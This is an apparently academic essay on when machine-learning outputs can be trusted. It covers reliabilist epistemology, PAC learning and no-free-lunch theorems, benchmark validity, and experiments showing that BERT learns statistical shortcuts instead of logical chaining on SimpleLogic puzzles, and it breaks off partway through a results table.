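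The social assessment came from other doctors. Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team agreed that doctors should not give it to patients with weak immune systems, which narrowed the range of patients for whom the suggestion was good. But this debate was about the drug, and it would have been just as relevant if someone had picked baricitinib at random. It seems to be more a check on one conclusion than evidence that the algorithm is reliable.

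Durán admits that he has no full account of how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, as they do in his other main example. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its area under the curve, a standard measure, was 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, but it is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just overfitting.

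Durán holds that the network's output doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate it is, because the network uses nothing that researchers know about crime. It is hard to see how a plain reliabilist could agree, because Goldman's theory would seem to justify believing the outputs if the network really did pick out criminals among new people. A plain reliabilist would do better to reply that success on one collection of photographs doesn't show that the network can do this. Durán also doubts that the score would be as high on a larger and more diverse collection. But he lets a conflict with background knowledge outweigh a high score, which makes his theory more demanding than his definition of reliability suggests.

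### Reliable over which inputs?

We can describe the process that produces any belief more or less broadly, and its success rate can differ greatly depending on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the right description.

How reliable a process is depends on how narrowly we describe it. Suppose a network reads scans from 10,000 patients and gets 9,900 right, but gets only 120 right among the 200 patients over eighty. Its output for Maria, who is 84, is "no tumour", and her doctor believes it. The process behind that belief is 99% reliable if we describe it as "reading scans with this network", but 60% reliable if we describe it as "reading scans of people over eighty with this network". Narrowing it further to unusually sharp scans from people over eighty would give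 another figure. The narrowest description is "reading this exact scan". If the network always gives the same answer to the same scan, that process is either 100% or 0% reliable, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that we use the broadest class of cases within which no further factor changes the success rate. This rules out the 99% figure for Maria, because age changes the success rate. The advice is sensible, but developers have to find the factors that matter, and each division leaves fewer test cases per class. If only five patients over eighty had sharp scans, getting four of them right is very weak evidence of reliability. The classes could also shrink back to a single scan, since some combination of pixels will always separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones.

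Another reply, which Michael Bishop defended in 2010, is that everyone has this problem. A doctor who rejects reliabilism but looks at test results still has to decide whether the 99% or the 60% applies to Maria. This seems correct, but it doesn't help the doctor decide which figure to use.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. He gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its reported success in the United States was partly exaggerated, and in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. He also describes a model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate, but the patients had not all received the same care. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go without treatment would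 change the conditions that made it accurate.

*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) proposes a way to assess each prediction separately. The method finds the training examples closest to the new input, comparing both the inputs and the values inside the network. If the labels of these neighbours agree with the prediction, it has support. If they disagree, or there are no close neighbours, the method flags the prediction as lacking justification. This could warn Maria's doctor if the network was trained on few scans like hers. The method would help less when a network has learned a shortcut. For the network that counts conditionals, the nearest neighbours of a long logic puzzle would probably be other long puzzles, most of them with the answer "yes", so a wrong "yes" could look well supported.

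### Reliability without a reason to believe in it

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman was irrational to believe this, because from Norman's own point of view it could only be an accident that he was right. Keith Lehrer later imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted an accurate thermometer that puts thoughts about the temperature into his head. Truetemp thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature.

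Goldman had already argued in 1979 that a belief isn't justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. This condition might exclude Norman's belief, since he could have reflected that he had no evidence of a special power and that people who claim to have one are usually wrong. This is less convincing for someone who has never heard of clairvoyants. In the 1990s Goldman suggested instead that we judge a belief by checking whether the method that produced it is on a mental list of approved methods, which doesn't include clairvoyance. That may explain why we think Norman's belief is unjustified, but it doesn't show whether we are right.

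If a trained network has beliefs, it resembles Truetemp, because training gave it patterns without evidence that they are reliable. A radiologist who has read the test results is in a better position than either man. The closest human case would be a doctor whose hospital adds a network's diagnoses to her files without telling her where they came from. Even if 99% of them are right, she has no particular reason to trust them. Once she reads the test report, she has a reason, although the network hasn't changed. So even if Goldman is right about justification in general, people who want to use a network responsibly need evidence that it is reliable, and the network's own assurances would be rule-circular evidence.

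### What a test record leaves open

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a record of correct answers, the obvious evidence of reliability, is not enough by itself. The record of deep learning in general is of little use because nobody can see all the failed attempts. One network's score on new examples is more relevant, but training often yields many networks with equally good scores that behave differently in use. Also, in many fields extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set will miss many of them.

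Scientists would normally examine how a model works to find out where it might fail, but they can't do this with an opaque network. Duede still thinks they can be justified in relying on one, but for reasons philosophers have yet to work out. He denies that these are the same as the reasons for trusting a human expert or a thermometer, which works by a known physical process. In a later paper, which uses the example of a mathematician and her four-colouring network, Duede and Davey seem to give track records more weight as a justification.

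Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* argues that statistical analysis alone can never establish reliability. Statistics deals well with errors whose distribution we know, such as the scatter in repeated measurements. Other errors arise because the model is wrong or the data are unrepresentative, and we can estimate these only by making more assumptions. Data can't settle which assumptions to make, because models that fit the same data can disagree about new cases, as "green" and "grue" do. We can therefore use a test score to estimate future errors only if we assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. The error bounds of statistical theory also need an assumption of this kind.

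The network's own confidence is not a safe substitute. Scorzato points to images that a network misclassifies with over 99% confidence, even though they look to a person just like images it classifies correctly.

Scorzato acknowledges that traditional science also depends on assumptions. Newton's laws passed more than two centuries of tests before physicists found cases where they fail. But Newton's theory has only a few assumptions, which are the same for planets and pendulums, so physicists can state them and agree on which rival theories to compare it with. A deep network may have billions of weights, and its answers can depend on their starting values and on small details of training. Since nobody knows which of these details matter, Scorzato counts them all as assumptions.

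He considers a model interpretable if it has a short, simple list of assumptions, even if people can't follow every step. A large physics simulation qualifies because a few equations determine its result, though nobody could redo it by hand. He concludes that a model must be interpretable before anyone can plausibly assess its reliability.

A reliabilist could reply that a process can be reliable even if nobody can assess it, but this leaves the user in the same position as Norman. A better reply is that the assumptions are sometimes easy to defend. Scorzato himself mentions software that reads printed characters in a limited number of fonts, where developers might be able to train on nearly the whole range of possible inputs. His argument is much stronger for a medical network that will be used in hospitals its developers have never seen.

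### When opacity doesn't matter

Scientists don't always need to rely on a network's answer. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity matters when scientists treat an output as a finding, but not when they use it to decide what to investigate. One of his examples concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Some mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric quantities were connected to its algebraic ones, which include a number called the signature. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for chance, so there probably was a connection.

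They then measured how much each geometric quantity affected the network's error, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to formulate a conjecture. The network was wrong on more than a fifth of knots, but it was accurate enough to help them identify the relevant quantities. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof makes no use of the network, so anyone can accept the theorem without trusting it.

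Protein structure prediction is a less clear case. Duede cites it as an example of treating a network's outputs as findings, while Scorzato lists it among the uses where an independent check establishes reliability. Both descriptions can be right, because one biologist may publish a predicted structure as a result and another may treat it as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

### The same answers from a different structure

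The knot researchers used their analysis of the network only as a hint. Other scientists explain how a network makes its predictions and then treat that as an explanation of the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (June 2026), Oh and Jin argued that reliability and faithfulness alone never justify this step. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computes. Neither requires the model to work the same way as the thing it predicts.

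DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on markers at the edges of the images, which differed between the sources of the positive and negative scans. Further testing exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

If sick patients everywhere were positioned differently from healthy ones for their X-rays, testing could not show whether a network relied on position or on signs of disease. Both kinds of network would make the same predictions at every hospital. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one could reveal the difference, but researchers would have to know enough to arrange that case.

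In Oh and Jin's last case, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input but have different internal structures. Suppose someone drops one marble into a jar on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. One model finds the total after *n* days by adding 1 + 2 + … + *n*, and the other calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A faithful explanation of the second model describes a multiplication and a halving, but the marbles accumulated only by addition. Reliability and faithfulness are perfect for both models, so we can't use these measures to tell which one works like the jar. A scientist who happened to have the first model would be right about the jar if she trusted the explanation, but only by luck, because her evidence would have been just as good with the second.

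One reply is to allow only models with the right causal structure. Oh and Jin answer that knowledge of the structure then comes from the people who imposed it, and that the model may still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon. They agree with Durán that reliability can justify believing a prediction. Their argument seems correct, though it leaves open how much an experiment on the phenomenon itself could add.

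### Decisions about people

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can morally justify using the output in decisions that seriously affect people. They argue that a person must be able to contest such a decision and that somebody must be accountable for it. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. A prisoner can't explain extenuating circumstances to the model. The score also depends on how often people in a similar group were rearrested, and doesn't explain why this prisoner would be.

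This last point also applies to a printed table of re-arrest rates, which is completely transparent, so opacity can't be the whole problem. Courts can also let people contest a decision without changing the model. A judge can hear the prisoner's evidence and set the score aside, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. Smart and colleagues recommend something similar, a "moral wrapper" of carefully designed human procedures around the model. Their objection therefore doesn't refute reliabilism as a theory of when to believe an output, but it does show that a justified belief about someone's risk doesn't settle what a court may do to him. The procedures would also have to give people the relevant error rates. A prisoner in a group for which the scores are right only 60% of the time could hardly make his case if the court had published only the overall figure of 99%.

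## Statistical guarantees for learned rules

Any error rate that a court or hospital publishes comes from a sample of past cases, but people use it to decide whether to trust the answer in the next case. Statistical theory gives conditions under which this is reasonable. The simplest result applies to a single network that has finished training and made no errors on its test cases.

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 logic puzzles at random and the network answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. It is 5% when *p* is just under 0.1%, and smaller for any higher *p*. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would have raised this bound to about 0.16%. To claim fewer than one error in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

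The calculation works for a network of any size, even one that nobody understands, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that the tests are independent. If the developer wrote only 100 puzzles and made thirty versions of each by changing the names, the network might get all thirty versions of a puzzle right or all thirty wrong. She would then in effect have only 100 tests, and could claim only that the error rate is below about 3%.

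The other condition is that the puzzles the network is used on come from the same distribution as the test puzzles. The network that chains for three rounds and then counts could pass all 3,000 tests if none of them needed more than three rounds. Its mistakes on puzzles that need more rounds wouldn't contradict the test result, which applies only to the distribution the test puzzles came from.

The "95% confidence" figure describes how often the testing procedure leads to false claims, though it is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this particular network is good. In a batch of 1,000 networks that all get 0.2% of puzzles wrong, two or three would probably pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and the claim that their error rate is "below 0.1%" would be false for each of them.

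### Choosing a rule from many candidates

Training selects one setting of the weights from many because that setting fits the training examples. A good fit to those examples is therefore weaker evidence that the learned rule is reliable than a good score on new examples.

Suppose a program searches a million candidate rules for one that makes no mistakes on 16,800 training examples. A rule with an error rate above 0.1% has at most about one chance in 20 million of a perfect record, so the chance that any of the million candidates has both such an error rate and a perfect record is at most about 5%. If the program finds a rule with a perfect record, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than 0.1%. She would need only 3,000 examples for the same confidence in a single rule chosen before seeing the data.

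Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) developed a general theory of such guarantees. Valiant illustrates it with an urn that contains a huge number of marbles of a few types. For ten types, his formula gives about 2,900 draws, whatever their proportions. After that many draws, there is a more than 99% chance that the types drawn account for at least 99% of the marbles in the urn. The sample may miss some rare types, and an unlucky sample may miss common ones. Researchers now call a rule with these two qualifications "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

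The modern definition, which Sterkenburg sets out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), starts with a class *H* of candidate rules. *H* is learnable if there is a learning method *A* with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size *m* such that, for every distribution *D* and every sample *S* size of *m* or more,

Pr[ error of *A*(*S*) ≤ error of the best rule in *H* + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

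*A*(*S*) is the rule the method picks after seeing *S*, a set of independent draws from *D*. Both error rates are also calculated under *D*. The sample size depends on *H*, ε and δ but not on *D*, so the developer doesn't need to know the distribution. The examples and the later inputs must still come from the same distribution.

The guarantee is relative to *H*. For example, *H* could be the class of counting rules, each of which answers "yes" if a puzzle has at least *k* conditionals, for some number *k*. This class is very easy to learn. But if the number of conditionals has nothing to do with the answer, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, every rule in the class is wrong half the time, and a method that returned any of them would still satisfy the guarantee.

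How easily a class can be learned depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The counting rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label a single puzzle either way, but no counting rule answers "yes" to a short puzzle and "no" to a longer one. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the sample size that guarantees a given ε grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to learnability. Sterkenburg mentions the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points.

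These guarantees are of little use for large networks. Suppose an image classifier has a hundred million weights, each of which can take 65,536 values. By the same reasoning as for the million rules, guaranteeing an error rate below even 10% would take more than ten billion examples. Yet classifiers of about this size have done well after training on roughly a million images. The guarantees can be so pessimistic partly because they have to hold for the worst possible distribution. Sterkenburg says the theory seems unable to explain why deep networks do well on new inputs, though he thinks parts of it may survive in whatever replaces it. For now, the usable guarantee for a trained network comes from testing it on fresh examples.

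### Why data alone are not enough

Letting *H* contain every possible rule avoids the choice of a class and ensures that the best rule in it is perfect, but the examples then don't favour any prediction about new inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner that has tried six kinds has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of them, exactly one right in two of them, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four, it is wrong half the time, and so is a learner that always predicts the opposite.

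In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, now called no-free-lunch theorems. If we average evenly over all the ways the world might label the inputs, every learning algorithm is wrong half the time on inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers often choose the method that does best on held-out data, but on his view this has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst.

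Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Giving every labelling the same weight treats the label of each new bowl as a coin toss, however many bowls the learner has tried, and so assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. They answer that he must first justify his own assumption, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning situations. Their objection seems right, and it defeats the claim that all algorithms are equally good.

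A weaker claim, which requires no averaging, is that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, meaning that it selects some functions over others when several are consistent with the data. A developer who chooses the class *H* makes part of this bias explicit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many standard methods should be understood as taking two inputs, the data and a class. We can then justify picking the rule in *H* that best fits the data, rather than the one that fits worst, without claiming that the method would succeed in every possible situation. The developer still needs some reason to think that *H* contains a good rule for her problem.

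Nobody can fully describe the inductive bias that a neural network gets from its design and training. A perfect record on 3,000 fresh puzzles is good evidence that the bias suits puzzles of that kind, because an unsuitable bias would probably have caused mistakes. But if developers have trained and tested the network only on short puzzles, trusting it on longer ones means assuming that its bias favours full chaining.

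### Reasoning from premises that are usually true

Many conclusions depend on several learned rules, so we also need to know how their errors combine. Valiant proposed PAC-Semantics to handle this in *Robust logics* (2000). Logicians normally require a valid formula to be true in every possible case. Belle and Juba point out in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) that a learned rule can't be expected to meet that standard except in extreme situations, such as when the learner has seen every case without noise.

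*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) gives the weaker standard. Let *D* be a distribution over cases, where each case makes every basic statement either true or false. A formula is (1 − ε)-valid under *D* if it is true in a case drawn from *D* with probability at least 1 − ε. In any single case, the formula is either true or false, as in ordinary logic.

In Juba's example, we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we see that most of the birds don't eat fish. A bird that doesn't eat fish isn't a penguin, so it flies. If "this bird doesn't eat fish" is 90%-valid and the two background rules have no exceptions, "this bird flies" is at least 90%-valid, although nobody has watched any of the birds fly.

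The general theorem is that if premises ψ₁, …, ψₖ together entail a conclusion φ in ordinary logic, and each ψᵢ is (1 − εᵢ)-valid under the same distribution *D*, then φ is at least (1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ))-valid under *D*. The proof is short:

1. Because the premises entail φ, φ is true in every case where all of them are true. So in every case where φ is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that φ is false is therefore no higher than the probability that at least one premise is false.
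3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no higher than the sum of their separate probabilities. Adding them up counts every relevant case at least once, and counts some cases more than once if the things can happen together. This is the union bound.
4. Each premise ψᵢ is false with probability at most εᵢ, so φ is false with probability at most ε₁ + … + εₖ.

With 20 premises, each 99%-valid, the conclusion is at least 80%-valid. With 100 such premises, the errors add up to 100%, so there is no guarantee. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent. If we know how they are related, we can often guarantee more. The table gives the probability that all the premises are true, and the conclusion is true at least that often.

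| Premises, each false in 1% of cases | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 81.8% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

Juba proves that the union bound is the best possible without further knowledge of *D*, as long as the errors add up to less than 100% and no premise follows from the others. The worst case is a distribution in which the errors never coincide.

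The number of steps in the derivation makes no difference, because a premise's error counts only once even if the premise is used ten times, and sound steps add no error. But learned premises have a second source of doubt, because the PAC guarantee for each one holds only with probability 1 − δ. The δs add up just as the εs do. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a conclusion from 100 learned premises is at least 95%-valid. If she divides both allowances equally among the premises, she has to be 99.95% confident that each one is 99.95%-valid. That takes about 15,200 cases without a failure, though she can use the same cases to test every premise.

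These calculations also assume that she would notice any failure. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) gives the example of a survey in which people with unusually high or low incomes are less willing to state them, so the missing answers may be the ones that would refute a rule. If only one failure in ten is visible, 3,000 cases without a visible failure support a claimed error rate of about 1% instead of 0.1%.

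In ordinary logic, a conditional such as "if Alice is kind, she is happy" counts as true whenever Alice isn't kind. Suppose 1% of people are kind and none of those are happy. The conditional is then 99%-valid, but a user who applies it only to kind people will be wrong every time. The theorem still holds, because deriving "Alice is happy" also requires the premise "Alice is kind", which is only 1%-valid. The user's mistake is to assume that the 99% figure for the whole population also applies to kind people alone.

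### When the step itself is learned

The theorem fits a system, such as Valiant's, that learns statements and then reasons from them by fixed rules. According to *AI Reasoning Systems* (Cheng, 2018), the developer supplies templates for the rules, and training fills in only the function that predicts one relation from others. A separate, untrained deduction algorithm then applies the rules. In an ordinary neural network, training also produces the step from premises to conclusion. Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise and Achilles shows that this step isn't another premise. The theorem limits the harm from false premises but assumes that every step is sound.

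The union bound can still help if we apply it to the steps. Suppose a developer trains a network to carry out one round of chaining. She gives it a list of facts and some conditionals, it returns a longer list, and she feeds that list back in for the next round. If the list is wrong after five rounds, the network must have made its first mistake in one of them, and its input in that round was still correct. The probability that the final list is wrong is therefore at most the sum of five probabilities, one for each round, that the network makes a mistake when given the correct list for that round.

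This has the same form as Juba's theorem, except that it no longer involves a single distribution. The lists in the fourth round are longer than the starting lists and may be harder for the network. Suppose its error rate is 1% on starting lists and doubles with each round, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The sum is 31%, so the final list is correct at least 69% of the time. A developer who had tested only starting lists might have added 1% five times and expected at least 95%. The bound applies to learned steps only if she measures the error rate separately on the correct inputs for each round.

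This bound counts the final list as wrong after a single mistake, so later rounds don't affect it. A network that can repair its mistakes may therefore do better than the bound suggests. Later rounds matter more when estimating how many facts on the final list are wrong, because one false fact can give the network an input unlike any in its tests, and the network may then add many more false facts.

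The measurements are harder to get for a chatbot's written argument, which has no single correct next line. The developer would have to collect partial arguments that the model wrote, keep those without mistakes, and check the next step of each. This requires a person or a program that can judge single steps reliably.

### What a benchmark score supports

Developers mostly report how well a model does on a benchmark, a public set of test questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. People then draw much broader conclusions than the 3,000-test calculation allows. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a theory of validity from psychological testing, where a similar problem arises when employers treat a score on a set of puzzles as a measure of intelligence. On this approach, validity belongs to a particular conclusion from a score and not to the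 test itself. They distinguish five conclusions, each with its own conditions:

- **Generalisation:** the model would do equally well on new questions from the same source. The questions must be independent of the model and of one another, come from a single distribution, and be numerous enough.
- **Extrapolation:** it would do equally well on related benchmarks. This takes evidence from other data and other ways of scoring.
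- **Conceptualisation:** the score measures success at the task itself, such as recognising images. The questions must cover the task, and the scoring must reflect what counts as doing it well.
- **Predictability:** the best score so far is about the best that any model could achieve. Researchers must have tried enough kinds of model on enough data, with the relevant facts recorded.
- **Decision:** people should act on the model's output in a certain way. The policy must serve its goal, treat groups fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system.

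ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The best reported error rate on its classification test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original method as closely as they could, and models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. They blamed subtle differences in how they had collected the images, which would mean that even a deliberate attempt to sample from the same distribution twice had failed. Another possible cause is that researchers had been adjusting their models to the old test set for years, so it was no longer independent of them. But one would then expect the gap to be larger for newer and more accurate models, and it was smaller.

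The models stayed in much the same order on the new images, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports rankings better than it supports absolute scores. Rankings may be all that researchers need to track progress. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong, because even the best classifier available could be wrong too often.

Low scores can be misread too. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This doesn't prove that grades are inherently unpredictable. The study covered only 4,242 families but recorded almost 13,000 features for each, and it left out some things that mattered, such as the strong support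 from people outside her immediate family that helped one teenager do better than predicted. Similarly, if every network so far fails on some kind of puzzle, there may still be a reliable rule that training could find.

People most want to draw conclusions about language models' general abilities, such as reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka think such conclusions also need a theory of what the ability is and which questions require it. Without one, it is hard to tell whether something irrelevant, such as the number of conditionals in a logic puzzle, is raising or lowering the scores.

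## Experiments on logical rules when the data change

Counting the conditionals in a logic puzzle can raise a network's score only as long as the count correlates with the right answer. Researchers can test whether a network depends on such a feature by sampling the puzzles differently, so that the correlations change but the correct rule doesn't. A network that chains conditionals perfectly will score 100% on both the original and the new puzzles. Zhang and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on SimpleLogic, the family of puzzles about Alice, and the network failed. Newer models do better, but how much better depends on what the researchers change.

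### A network that could solve every puzzle

A SimpleLogic puzzle has between 5 and 30 properties, or predicates, from a list of 150 adjectives, and at most four times as many conditionals. Each conditional is a definite clause, with one to three properties joined by "and" in its if-part and a single property in its then-part. None contains "or" or "not". A puzzle's depth ranges from 0 to 6. If the answer is "yes", the depth is the number of rounds of chaining in the shortest proof. If the answer is "no", it is how far someone working backwards from the question has to search before every possible proof fails.

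Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They also showed that it was large enough for the task, by choosing a set of weights by hand. BERT has twelve layers, or successive stages of calculation. In the hand-built version, the first layer sorts the text into separate facts and conditionals, and later layers each carry out a round of chaining:

1. For each property in an if-part, the layer looks for a proof of that property elsewhere in the puzzle. It assigns a value between 0.8 and 1 if it finds one, and between 0 and 0.2 if it doesn't.
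2. It adds up the three values for each if-part, counting an empty place as true. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three properties have proofs, and at most 2.2 if any of them lacks one.
3. It marks the then-part as proved if the sum reaches 2.4.

A network of this kind with *n* layers solves every SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most *n* − 2 rounds. The twelve-layer version scored 100% on puzzles up to depth 10. So there are weights that make BERT chain correctly, and the remaining question was whether training would produce them.

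### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give a very monotonous collection, because over 99.99% of them have 30 properties and 120 conditionals. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods:

- **Rule-priority:** a program draws the facts and conditionals at random, picks a property to ask about, and works out the answer by chaining.
- **Label-priority:** the program first marks each property as true or false at random. It then adds facts and conditionals that agree with the marks, so it knows the answer before the puzzle is complete.

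They generated 80,000 puzzles at each of the seven depths with each method, or 560,000 per collection, and set some aside for testing. Each method can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
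| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

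Training on both collections didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues altered the label-priority method slightly, so that puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, little better than chance. The correct rule is the same for every collection, so they concluded that BERT had not learned to reason.

The network trained on label-priority puzzles did worse on rule-priority puzzles at depth 2 than at depth 6, which doesn't fit the idea that it chains rules and only makes mistakes on hard puzzles. The network trained on rule-priority puzzles is harder to judge. Its accuracy on the new collection stayed above 99% up to depth 2 and then fell steadily, as one might expect of a network that chains rules for a few rounds and then falls back on something else. Saying that it "has not learned to reason" may overlook a partial success.

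Zhang and colleagues call their result a paradox because the training method covers the whole problem space. But covering a puzzle only means giving it some chance of appearing, and that chance may be tiny. At depth 6, BERT's error rate rose from 4.5% on rule-priority puzzles to 42.7% on label-priority ones. An increase of more than ninefold is possible only if some of the puzzles BERT got wrong are more than nine times as common in the second collection as in the first. This is consistent with statistical theory, whose guarantees don't extend to a new distribution.

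### How much the shortcuts explain

In the rule-priority collection, "yes" is the more common answer once there are more than about 40 conditionals. Zhang and colleagues found other shortcuts. Extra facts, like extra conditionals, make "yes" more likely because they can only add to what is provable. Long if-parts make "yes" less likely because every property in them must be proved.

To test whether BERT used the number of conditionals to predict answers, the researchers built a balanced rule-priority collection, in which "yes" and "no" were about equally common for each number of conditionals up to 80. At depth 6, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original puzzles to 88.3% on the balanced ones. The researchers argue that only reliance on the count can explain this drop. However, a network trained on the balanced collection also scored lower on it (94.4%) than on the original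 (97.0%), so the balanced puzzles may simply be a little harder. The label-priority puzzles provide better evidence, because training on balanced data raised accuracy on them at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. Reliance on the count evidently explains some of the failure, but not most of it.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) generated new puzzles by the same methods and measured how features of the puzzles correlated with the answer "yes" (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The number of facts had a correlation of 0.12 in rule-priority data and −0.17 in label-priority data. For the number of times the queried property appears, the correlations were 0.43 and −0.07. A network that learned these shortcuts from one collection would be misled by them in the other. The negative correlation for facts also limits the argument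 from logic. An extra fact can't make anything unprovable, so the correlation must come from how the label-priority program builds its puzzles.

### Whether anyone can remove them

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all the shortcuts is infeasible. To remove one, they discard surplus puzzles until the two answers are equally common. If a proportion *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "yes", keeping the same number of such puzzles requires generating at least 0.5/(1 − *p*) times as many. Among rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", so about 5.5 times as many are needed. Among those that also mention about 2.7 properties per statement, the proportion is 97.5% and the factor is 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 conditionals, the proportion is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6. Balancing only the number of conditionals, and only up to 80, required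 generating 5.6 million puzzles.

This is a strong argument against discarding puzzles, but there are other ways to weaken a shortcut. Vompa and Tammet edit a puzzle to create a near-twin with the opposite answer. For example, their program removes a conditional that a proof needs and adds a useless one with the same then-part, so the number of conditionals stays the same. Adding these twins to the rule-priority data only doubled its size, and it reduced the correlation between the number of conditionals and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02 and weakened several other shortcuts at once.

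They concede that subtler shortcuts may survive. A network might learn to tell edited puzzles from originals and use opposite shortcuts for the two kinds. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem right that nobody can certify a collection as free of shortcuts. But chaining is always right, which is true of almost no shortcut, so a training method that makes chaining easy enough to find could favour it even if some shortcuts remain.

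The problem also appears outside logic, in puzzles about what a character in a story believes. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (June 2026) reports that training language models on a collection of these puzzles with shortcuts raised their scores on that collection but harmed their performance on others. This happened whether the models learned by imitating example answers or from rewards. Training with rewards on cleaner data did improve performance on other collections.

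### The experiment repeated in 2026

Vompa and Tammet trained small networks on rule-priority puzzles and tested them on label-priority ones. Like BERT, these networks had to answer directly, without writing any steps. The researchers tried three changes to the training. They added the edited twins, let every part of the network's representation of a puzzle draw on the whole puzzle, and trained the network to write out a chain of deductions as a separate task alongside answering directly. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers, in per cent, for puzzles with up to 30 properties and a depth of at most 6.

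| Network | Rule-priority (as in training) | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, none of the changes | 87.9 | 56.8 |
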